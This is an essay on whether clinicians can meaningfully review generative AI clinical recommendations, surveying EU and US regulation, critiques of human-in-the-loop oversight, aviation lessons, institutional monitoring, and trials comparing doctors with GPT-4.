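# Can a Clinician Meaningfully Oversee Generative AI That Makes Clinical Recommendations?

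## The view that a clinician's review is the right safeguard

A generative AI system composes new text or other content in response to a prompt or a patient record. Many hospitals, regulators and medical bodies think such a system may propose a diagnosis, test or treatment as long as a licensed professional reads the proposal and decides what to do with it. The professional is expected to catch the system's errors before they reach the patient. European Union law requires developers and hospitals to make this review possible, while United States law exempts some software from the regulator's scrutiny because a clinician can review its recommendations.

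### The case for it

The World Health Organization (WHO) states the principle most broadly. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its position as human control over healthcare systems and medical decisions. In January 2024 the WHO applied the principle to large multimodal models, which are generative systems that can take in images and other data as well as text. At the same time, it warned that people who use these models may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or hand over difficult choices they ought to make themselves.

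One reason to insist on a clinician's review is that the patient's record is incomplete, and a language model that reads it has little else to go on. A nurse who watched the patient struggle to the bathroom, or a doctor who knows that the daughter who gave the injections has moved away, may have a decisive fact that nobody wrote down. Atiku and colleagues found something similar when they analysed 64 public Reddit threads from nursing, medical and health informatics communities. Contributors described a patient's readiness to go home as depending on records, several professionals, bedside observation and the family. These are self-reports by mostly anonymous people, and the researchers did not observe any AI-assisted discharge. The finding also suggests a weakness in relying on a clinician's review, because if the knowledge is spread over several people, the one who approves the AI's output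 may have only part of it.

Another reason is that clinicians have professional duties. A doctor or nurse owes the patient a standard of care, and a licensing board can question, discipline or strike off someone who falls short, which it cannot do to software. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US medical licensing boards, said in 2024 guidance that the doctor is responsible for the use of AI in a patient's care and should be able to give a medical reason for following a system's recommendation. The patient can then ask a named person to explain the decision, in addition to any remedy under malpractice law.

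Patients may also want a human to decide. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said they would feel uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. This is fairly weak support, because few patients had used a chatbot by then, and Pew asked about reliance on AI rather than whether a doctor's review would reassure them. I think many clinicians would say a better argument is that the right treatment often depends on what the patient values, so someone has to ask the patient.

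European data protection law gives this wish some legal backing, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides safeguards against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician usually remains the formal decision-maker. As a result, the clinician's involvement may weaken the patient's claim to an explanation.

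Some supporters of review would not require it everywhere. Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), who work in anaesthesia and intensive care in Italy, accept in *Balancing Innovation and Control* that checking every AI output is neither practical nor always necessary. They would scale review to the harm a patient could suffer, keep it for high-stakes work such as diagnosis, triage and treatment, and enforce it through medical device certification. They also suggest that vetted peer clinicians verify AI answers, perhaps in return for education credits or pay. They claim that a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or approves an AI output before it takes effect, guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. This needs qualification, because the human reviewer is the one prone to that bias. A second clinician might correct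 the first's bias, but could equally share it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has the most detailed account of what a reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes much medical software. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when staff use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the developer could reasonably foresee. Such misuse surely includes a busy doctor approving text after a glance. The oversight measures must fit the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. The developer can build them into the product or specify them for the hospital (the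 "deployer") to carry out.

Article 14 then lists what the developer must enable the overseer to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Someone overseeing a tool that proposes antibiotics, for example, would need to know if it does worse with patients with kidney disease, and to notice if its suggestions change after a software update.

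The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The drafters singled out systems that give people recommendations to act on. These include clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice about a patient while leaving the decision to them. But the clause covers only awareness, and a doctor who knows about the bias can still succumb to it.

The clinician must also interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. Ankolekar gives the example of a system that marks a lung nodule as 87% likely to be malignant and supplies a heat map of the scan. The radiologist can see what the system concluded but cannot tell her patient why. A large language model (LLM) can write a well-worded rationale, but that rationale is itself generated text and may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

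The overseer must be free, in any particular situation, to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar. A safe halt matters little for a tool that only suggests a diagnosis, since the clinician can ignore the suggestion, but an agentic system carries out several steps itself, and stopping it midway could leave a test ordered without anyone being told.

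Article 26 adds duties for the hospital. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, highlights the article's second paragraph, which requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Breaching the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The guide also cites an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

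### Which generative tools count as high-risk, and from when

A clinical system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent assessor called a notified body must check it before sale. Whether software is a device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. An LLM sold to propose diagnoses or treatments will usually qualify, because European device rules generally require a notified body to check software that informs such decisions. The second is if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as the triage of emergency patients.

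Many AI tools used in health care fall outside the high-risk class. Atiku and colleagues explain that a documentation tool is high-risk if it is also a device that needs a notified body, not merely because it generates clinical text. A general-purpose chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical use has no medical purpose in law, even if a doctor pastes in a case and asks what to prescribe. Dennstädt and colleagues place chatbots that give general health information and symptom checkers on hospital websites in a more lightly regulated class, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, though a symptom checker sold for diagnosis might well be a device.

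These boundaries are based on the developer's stated purpose, which doesn't always match the clinical effect. For example, a summary that omits a drug allergy can influence what a clinician prescribes as much as an explicit recommendation can.

The dates have also changed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Guides written before the change, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, give August 2026. So a company selling a diagnostic LLM has no duty under Article 14 yet, although medical device law already applies to it.

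The scope may shift again before those dates. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes a narrower definition of "safety component", under which AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance would not automatically bring high-risk duties. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classifying systems. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 could matter more, since it would make the device regulations the main regime for AI-enabled medical devices. The Act already treats products in Section B of Annex I this way. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, shows that only a handful of articles apply to systems tied to those products, and Article 14, on human oversight, is not among them. If legislators moved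 medical devices into that section, any duty of human oversight would have to come from device law.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, clinician review helps decide whether a product comes before the regulator at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In December 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the definition of a device, provided that it meets all of these criteria:

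- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern such as an electrocardiogram trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

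The FDA gives its current reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. For software to pass the independent-review test, the FDA recommends that the developer identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. The output should also flag missing or unknown information about the individual patient.

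The FDA's examples show how much information a clinician may need to review a recommendation. A tool that lists treatments for kidney failure passes if it names the practice guidelines it follows and shows how the patient matches their criteria. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it fails because the clinician cannot properly see which inputs it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. A tool that ranks depression treatments fails because it does not provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

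The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the test, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse when decisions are urgent. It therefore regulates alerts for sepsis or stroke as devices. The FDA relies on clinician review for other software, but concedes that review is not an adequate safeguard for these urgent decisions.

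Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the January guidance with the 2022 version, finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA still reads the statute as calling for a list of options, as it did in 2022, but it will now not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". The change may matter more for oversight than it seems, because a clinician who is given one answer instead of a list is not prompted to compare options and can accept it with little thought.

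The FDA also now objects to urgent uses under the criterion on independent review, rather than the one on recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms that urgency still matters. Software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can benefit from the new leniency, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours.

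The guidance mentions AI and machine learning only as one technique a developer might describe, and does not mention LLMs, so its consequences for them must be inferred. A model that reads only notes and laboratory values could avoid the bar on images and signals. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* cites Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who thinks the FDA reversed its 2022 position on two uses. Under the guidance, the FDA now extends leniency to software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as the software does not analyse the image and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft.

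Independent review looks like the harder test for an LLM to pass, because the FDA wants the clinician to see how its logic was applied to the patient, and developers often cannot trace that themselves. A clinician can check much more when the system quotes the guideline passages it retrieved, with dates and links, than when it offers only its own fluent explanation. The FDA has not settled whether such an explanation could count as the basis of a recommendation.

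In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and monitoring after release. It set no new rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA paper ranks risk by how far a tool directs its user or acts on its own, and by the possible consequences of relying on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency asked whether agentic systems need extra scrutiny because they leave fewer chances for human review.

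### Two state laws

Some American states require review by a licensed professional by statute, though Utah's programme for AI prescription renewals takes the opposite approach. Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, lets a practitioner use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from the patient's record. The practitioner must act within the scope of their licence, follow the Texas Medical Board's standards when reviewing records the AI creates, and tell patients that AI is being used.

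Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can omit this notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

Like the FDA's test and the GDPR's Article 22, the California exemption removes another protection when a clinician is involved. California drops the notice to the patient, the FDA does not examine the product, and the GDPR's safeguards against automated decisions do not apply. This is reasonable if the clinician's review works, but if it does not, the patient has lost the other protection and gained little in return.

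### What the rules assume about the clinician

In a model that Atiku and colleagues build on, van de Sande and colleagues set four conditions for meaningful oversight, which is review that can actually find and correct a wrong output. The reviewer needs enough knowledge to judge the recommendation (epistemic capacity), time and attention to do so (cognitive space), and real freedom to reject it (decisional authority). The reviewer's action must also change what happens to the patient (intervention effectiveness). The rules address these conditions unevenly.

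| Rule | Knowledge | Time and attention | Freedom to reject | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required, with training | Unstated, unless "support" covers it | Required, with authority | Stated as an aim, with a power to stop the system |
| FDA independent-review test | Developer discloses the basis; training expected | Expected; urgent uses excluded | Assumed | Unstated |
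| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Assumed from the licence | Unstated | Assumed from the licence | Unstated |
| California Assembly Bill 3030 | Assumed from the licence | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

The most consistent gap is time for the review. In its examples of software that passes, the FDA writes that the intended professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies. Neither the developer nor the agency controls those working conditions, and a hospital can make the assumption false by adding patients to the clinic list. Article 26 comes closer to requiring enough time, since a hospital could hardly claim to support an overseer who has no time to look. But it leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and doesn't specify how much time the overseer needs.

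The criticism, sometimes made, that such rules require only a signature has some force against the California law, because the exemption depends on somebody having read the message and the statute sets no standard for the reading. The criticism is much weaker against Article 14. A hospital would breach Article 26 if it had an untrained junior doctor approve a system's recommendations with no practical power to refuse them, even if every recommendation was signed. A developer would breach Article 14 if its product hid its known limits or made its recommendations impractical to reject. Atiku and colleagues likewise read the European rules as concerned with what a reviewer is practically equipped to know and do.

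Article 14 requires the developer to enable the overseer to understand, interpret and override the AI's output, and the hospital must choose someone fit for the task. But under these two articles, neither has to show what share of wrong recommendations the overseer catches.

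## The view that individual clinicians cannot be the main safeguard

Several doctors, lawyers and philosophers believe that clinicians catch too few wrong recommendations to be relied on, and that telling them to be more careful will not help much. They would place the main responsibility on the systems' developers, the hospitals that buy them and the regulators who let them onto the market, though their reasons and proposed remedies differ.

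### Why attention fades when a system is usually right

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, that because people err, a safety plan that depends on their watchfulness is unreliable. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes one mechanism, called vigilance decrement, in which users of a system that rarely makes mistakes become less watchful over time and miss the few it does make.

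If a system proposes treatment for 20 patients a day and one proposal in 200 is wrong, the doctor reviewing them will see an error about once every ten working days, after approving roughly 199 sound proposals. A more accurate system makes errors rarer, so the reviewer may become a weaker safeguard as the product improves. Patients could still be better off, because there are fewer errors to miss.

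AHRQ also describes two habits of thought that affect which errors clinicians miss. Clinicians are less likely to consider rarer diagnoses after seeing a plausible suggestion, and they tend to scrutinise an output less when it matches what they already suspect. The second habit could be a particular problem with an LLM that reads the doctor's own notes, since the notes may lead it to the same mistaken diagnosis.

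Adler-Milstein and colleagues are among the milder critics of relying on vigilance, since they suggest design strategies to make it more effective.

### The work that regulators and hospitals leave to the clinician

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the problems with oversight begin well before a doctor sees a recommendation. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) describes three levels of oversight. National bodies such as the FDA can check whether a product works, and a hospital can check whether it works in its own setting. Much of the oversight is then left to the clinician in the room, who presumably knows the patient and can make sure the system is used safely.

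According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, which summarizes Price's article, both higher levels of oversight, the FDA and hospitals, rely on the clinician. The FDA's test of independent review, for example, leaves part of the checking to the clinician. Small or poorly funded hospitals often lack the expertise and staff for local testing, so they also rely on their clinicians.

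Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It performed well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor at another hospital could not detect this fault from a single X-ray and the algorithm's answer, but someone who compared its answers with the final diagnoses of several hundred patients would probably find it.

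Clinicians also cannot allow for weaknesses that nobody has disclosed. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, cites a study of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Results were reported by sex for fewer than a third of the devices and by age for fewer than a quarter. Performance can change after release. Systems that predict sepsis became much less accurate in 2020, when the pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospital.

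These examples mostly concern software that reads images or predicts risk. Price also describes a difficulty specific to LLMs, whose answers can change with the wording of a prompt, earlier messages, or the documents that a retrieval tool supplies. Two doctors who use the same product may get different advice about similar patients, and neither can easily find out.

Price also argues that requiring expert review can limit access to care, even if every reviewer is perfectly attentive. In an interview with Michigan Law, he imagines a tool that does work normally done by an ophthalmologist but needs an ophthalmologist to double-check its answers. A clinic without an ophthalmologist would gain nothing from the tool, so the requirement would keep it from the patients who have the least access to experts.

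### Harms that a single reviewer cannot see

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, make the most sweeping criticism. They write that human-in-the-loop oversight works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", for three connected reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on a scale that no individual clinician could. Clinicians work under constraints that stop them from questioning its outputs properly. And oversight that assumes one neutral reviewer misses "intersectional" harms, which fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

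A hypothetical case shows why the last of these is hard to detect. Suppose an LLM fails to recommend a needed cardiology referral for 12% of older women from an ethnic minority and 8% of everyone else. A family doctor who sees ten such women with chest pain in a year would expect about one missed referral at either rate. She might catch and correct that one, but she could not tell that the system was worse for this group.

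A hospital would have a better chance, but it would still need records of several hundred such women, including what happened to them afterwards, to distinguish 12% from 8% with reasonable confidence. Collecting enough records takes longer for narrower groups, so smaller hospitals would have to pool their data. The hospital must also have recorded ethnicity accurately.

Abulibdeh and colleagues draw partly on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people whose ordinary actions sustain an unjust structure share responsibility for changing it, even when none of them is individually to blame. On this view, a manager who shortens appointments and a developer who chooses unrepresentative data share responsibility for a bad recommendation that a doctor approves. In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) likewise object that relying on clinician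 oversight moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

The *Lancet* viewpoint also discusses low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians see very many patients with little time and few diagnostic resources. A plan that assumes a human is always available to review is unrealistic there, and Abulibdeh and colleagues think it may even add to the risk.

"Symbolic" is probably too strong a word for clinician oversight in general. A doctor who catches one wrong dose in three has protected some patients, even if the hospital was counting on her to catch them all. The argument about group harms is harder to answer, because it does not depend on how often clinicians miss individual errors.

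### Oversight that exists only on paper

Two researchers at Turkish universities introduce the term "epistemic placebo" in *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026). They use it for a measure that a hospital presents as oversight of AI outputs, and that leaves a documented appearance of compliance, but that lacks at least one of these:

- a designated reviewer who is competent in the relevant field
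- a specified review process with defined decision points
- enforceable consequences if staff do not comply
- a record of reviews and their outcomes that an auditor can check

An auditor would look for a named and qualified reviewer, records of whether that person accepted, rejected or changed each output, and an enforceable power to override. A hospital whose policy is only that "a clinician reviews all AI outputs" would fail. A clinic that relies on California's exemption for reviewed messages might also fail if it records only that somebody read them.

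This complaint differs from the one about attention because a tired reviewer is at least trying to find errors, whereas a placebo can lead a hospital to believe it has no problem to fix. The researchers add that phrases such as "AI Act compliant" may increase false confidence, and that managers who think they have dealt with oversight have less reason to pay for effective oversight. They present the effect of such labels as a hypothesis and propose testing it by having clinicians judge LLM outputs containing planted errors, some labelled "certified" and some not.

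The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) similarly states in a proposed policy that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard unless people with the right expertise have power at the right points. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that patients should be able to find out who is accountable for a decision and ask a human to reconsider it.

The definition concerns how a hospital organises review, so a hospital could have all four elements and still catch few errors, while a careful doctor with no formal process might catch many. It also makes an exception for partial oversight if the hospital has documented the gaps and set a date for closing them, which is sensible for an auditor but doesn't make patients any safer in the meantime.

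### The lesson from aviation

Airlines faced a version of this problem decades ago. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), who include eye doctors and Lufthansa flight safety staff, write in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that automation made flying safer and more consistent. But it also eroded pilots' manual skills and awareness, which made them more dependent on it. One senior pilot called the younger colleagues who relied on automation "children of the magenta line", after the course line on their displays.

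In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed on the approach to San Francisco, not realising they had misconfigured it. Because they also trusted the automation to monitor the speed, the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed.

From the late 1970s, investigators gradually persuaded the aviation industry to invest in pilots' abilities as well as in better machines. European rules now require 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good. To stay engaged, pilots can regularly record altitude, fuel and time to destination and compare them with the flight plan. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they do.

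The comparison between aviation and medicine holds best for skill and attention. A clinician, like a pilot, may see a long run of correct outputs and then face a rare failure. There are early signs that clinicians lose skill as pilots do. Ong and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to help find adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it, although other changes could explain part of the drop. Medicine has also copied aviation successfully before, for example with surgical checklists.

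The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. Patients vary biologically and make their own choices, whereas aircraft are built to a standard. Health care also often lacks the well-funded central bodies that enforce safety in aviation. The most important difference for generative AI is that an automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. Nobody has yet established whether developers can give an LLM comparable limits, and it may sound just as confident when it cannot handle a question as when it can. Feedback is also slower in medicine, because a pilot can compare two instruments in seconds but a doctor may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

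Ong and colleagues want hospitals to measure how clinicians perform without AI and to consider setting a minimum amount of unaided practice. Trainees might not get access to AI tools until they had basic competence. Simulations would include cases where the AI fails, and staff would sometimes lose access without warning so that trainers could see how they coped. Doctors rarely face regular testing of this kind after they qualify, although the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease tests its human graders.

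These proposals give hospitals a new duty but do not reduce the clinician's role. Ong and colleagues keep the doctor as "pilot-in-command". Simulator training also takes clinicians away from patients. Airline deaths have roughly halved every decade, but better aircraft and navigation presumably explain much of the decline, so the trend alone cannot show how much hospitals would gain from copying pilot training.

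### What institutions would do instead

The critics want much of the checking to happen before a clinician sees any recommendation. A hospital can start with silent deployment, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines as running a tool in the background and logging its outputs without showing them to anyone who makes decisions. Staff then compare the outputs with what happened to the patients. This would probably have revealed the pneumonia algorithm's flaws. The comparison is harder with an LLM that proposes treatments, because several plans may be reasonable and somebody has to read and grade the text.

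Silent testing also leaves out the clinician. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* therefore recommends that hospitals validate the entire pathway, including clinicians' responses and patient outcomes. For high-risk uses, it also calls for an advance plan for returning to the previous workflow.

Since nobody can examine every output with equal care, *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* sorts outputs into four tiers, each with a stricter check than the last.

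| Tier | What the LLM produces | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft or summary | Referral letter | Clinician reads it before it goes out |
| 2 | Reminder or checklist item | Bone scan overdue for a patient on long-term steroids | Traceable source, and a log of whether the clinician acted |
| 3 | Hypothesis or suggestion | List of possible diagnoses | Independent clinical validation, with a written reason for accepting or rejecting it |
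| 4 | Claim about evidence | Two drugs must not be combined | Citation to primary evidence, and formal institutional audit |

The hospital assigns the tier before it introduces the tool, but an LLM can easily move between tiers. If a doctor asks a summarising tool "what diagnosis fits these symptoms?", its use moves from Tier 1 to Tier 3. The stricter rules would then apply to the whole interaction, and the system would flag it in the audit trail. This depends on software that can reliably recognise a diagnosis or a claim about evidence in free text, and the essay does not explain how to build it.

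The plan also gives a lot of work back to clinicians. Tier 3 covers the substantive recommendations most likely to cause concern, and it requires the treating clinician to validate each one independently and write down why. The essay recommends that hospitals with few staff keep to the two lower tiers unless they have outside support, and log only whether someone reviewed each output. Such a log would not show whether the reviewer accepted, rejected or changed anything, which the essay itself lists as one of the signs of a placebo.

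Under the essay's scheme, developers, hospitals and clinical teams would also divide responsibility. Developers would answer for validating the model and managing its updates. Hospitals would answer for classifying outputs, making sure someone verifies them, detecting harm and keeping records, while clinical teams would do the daily checking. If a junior doctor changed a prescription because of an unverified drug warning, investigators would ask why the hospital's process let the warning through, as well as what the doctor did.

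The hospital would continue to monitor the system after launch. Price wants experts to audit random samples of a system's work, The Regulatory Review reports. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), a JAMA Summit report calls for tools similar to those used to monitor drugs. The hospital could also count overrides and near misses, and repeat its validation after a major update.

Monitoring is only useful if somebody can act on it. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, recommends deciding in advance which results would trigger retraining or suspension. A hospital that did this would find it harder to dismiss a bad result from a product it had already paid for. Abulibdeh and colleagues would give community-owned bodies the power to suspend a harmful system, and would move legal liability from clinicians to the organisations that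 design and deploy the tools. They would also treat AI as one input among several in a clinical discussion.

Van de Sande and colleagues share much of this programme, but their goal is to make the clinician's judgement an effective safeguard. As Duke Health's *Comment* explains, they want hospitals to build the four conditions (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene) into every stage from procurement to decommissioning. A hospital that followed them might refuse to buy a product that hides its sources, and might lengthen appointments before switching on a product it did buy. Adler-Milstein and colleagues and Ong and colleagues also want to strengthen the human reviewer.

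Price wants to rely less on that reviewer. In the short term, he would give clinicians clear, limited tasks, with training and support. In the long term, he would have the FDA and medical organisations test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight, so that places with little medical expertise could use them. If a trial showed that doctors caught only half of a system's errors, van de Sande and colleagues would presumably ask what the hospital had failed to give the doctors, while Price would be more likely to ask whether the system was safe enough without their review.

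### What institutions miss, and what nobody has measured

An institution can see patterns across patients but cannot judge the case in front of a doctor. Suppose a hospital audits an LLM that recommends blood thinners and finds that 98 of 100 recommendations are sound. The audit is useful, but the doctor cannot tell from it whether the recommendation for today's patient is sound. She may know that he has fallen three times this month, which auditors cannot find if nobody recorded it.

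This objection is convincing against replacing the clinician's review with audits alone. It is weaker against the claim that clinicians should not be the *main* safeguard, because audits and clinicians find different errors. Audits are good at finding recurring faults, such as poor advice for one group of patients, while a clinician is better placed to notice when generally sound advice is wrong for a particular patient. If the clinician misses such an error, there may be nobody else to catch it, so better institutions do not remove the need to know how well clinicians perform.

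Institutions also have a poor record of monitoring so far. The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunction in a database called MAUDE. Price cites a study which found that five devices accounted for 98% of the reports about AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Most reports described the problem simply as a malfunction. Across all medical devices, manufacturers submit almost 97% of reports, and nearly a third of reports arrive late. General-purpose chatbots can fall outside this system, since the FDA does not regulate them as devices.

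Hospitals have little financial reason to fill the gap, because insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring. According to Price, poorer health systems may therefore be unable to do it, and richer ones may lack the incentive. Even so, *Beyond the Algorithm*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites a December 2025 survey in which 84% of responding healthcare organisations had set up an AI governance committee. But having a committee is as weak a sign of patient safety as a clinician's signature, and a committee that never rejects or suspends anything could also give false reassurance.

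There is little evidence yet that any of these processes reduces harm. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* cites a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in clinical medicine, fewer than 3% of which addressed governance-related outcomes. The essay describes its own tiers as proposals that need testing before hospitals adopt them. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, also treats the value of such safeguards as dependent on whether safety and patients' autonomy improve in practice.

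The critics therefore have a stronger case against relying on clinicians than for relying on institutions. A fair test of institutional safeguards would introduce tiered checks and monitoring at some hospitals before others and compare how many patients are harmed by wrong recommendations. The hospital study proposed in the essay would compare the accuracy of LLM outputs before and after such safeguards. Accuracy is easier to measure than harm, but it could improve without changing patient outcomes.

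## The view that some decisions should need no clinician review

Some researchers, companies and public officials think an AI system should carry out certain tasks without a clinician approving each result. They would still have clinicians choose the tasks, take over the cases the system cannot handle and audit a sample of its work afterwards. This arrangement, in which the system acts alone within limits that people have set, is called bounded autonomy.

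### How review can make decisions worse

In a February 2025 New York Times essay, *The Robot Doctor Will See You Now*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that AI should handle suitable tasks independently so that doctors can concentrate on the cases that need them. They cited studies in which AI working alone did better than doctors who had its help, partly because doctors tended to stick to their first impressions even when the AI was right.

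For example, suppose a system is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases and the clinician reviewing it catches half of those errors, which prevents 2.5 mistakes. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the 95 sound recommendations, she adds 2.85 mistakes, so the final decisions are slightly less accurate than they would have been without her review.

More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound recommendations she spoils. Review improves accuracy only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If the system errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches half the errors improves accuracy only if she spoils fewer than about one in 200 sound recommendations.

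This formula counts all mistakes equally, which is a serious weakness. A reviewer who catches mostly dangerous errors, and whose own mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary blood tests, could protect patients while lowering average accuracy.

Advocates also argue that approving correct recommendations takes up time doctors could spend seeing patients. Some places, like the clinic with no ophthalmologist in Price's example, have nobody to do the approving. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of the hospital group Intermountain Health predicts that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035, and he sees AI as a way to cope with the shortage.

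### The trial behind much of the debate

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave early support to this view in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they recruited 50 American doctors, who could all use their usual reference works and search engines. Half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders did not know which group a doctor belonged to.

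The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, with a wide margin of error (2 to 30 points). Doctors would apparently have done much better by copying GPT-4's answers than by using it as an aid.

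In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), a later trial, several of the same researchers gave 92 doctors cases about how to manage a patient's care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so doctors do not always do worse than the model they are using, but in this trial they did not clearly improve on it either.

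### Why these results do not settle the matter

In both trials, doctors consulted a chatbot while working out their own answers. They were not approving or rejecting recommendations the system had already made, so neither trial tested whether clinicians should review an AI system's recommendations.

Both trials also used written cases. Somebody had already taken the history, examined the patient, ordered tests and decided what to write down. Goh and colleagues based their 2024 cases on real patients, but chose six from a set of 105, avoiding simple cases and extremely rare ones. Neither trial tested whether GPT-4 could detect that a patient was breathless after walking in from the waiting room, or identify which of several complaints mattered. Trials with real patients, such as those in Kenya and Nigeria, come closer to testing these skills.

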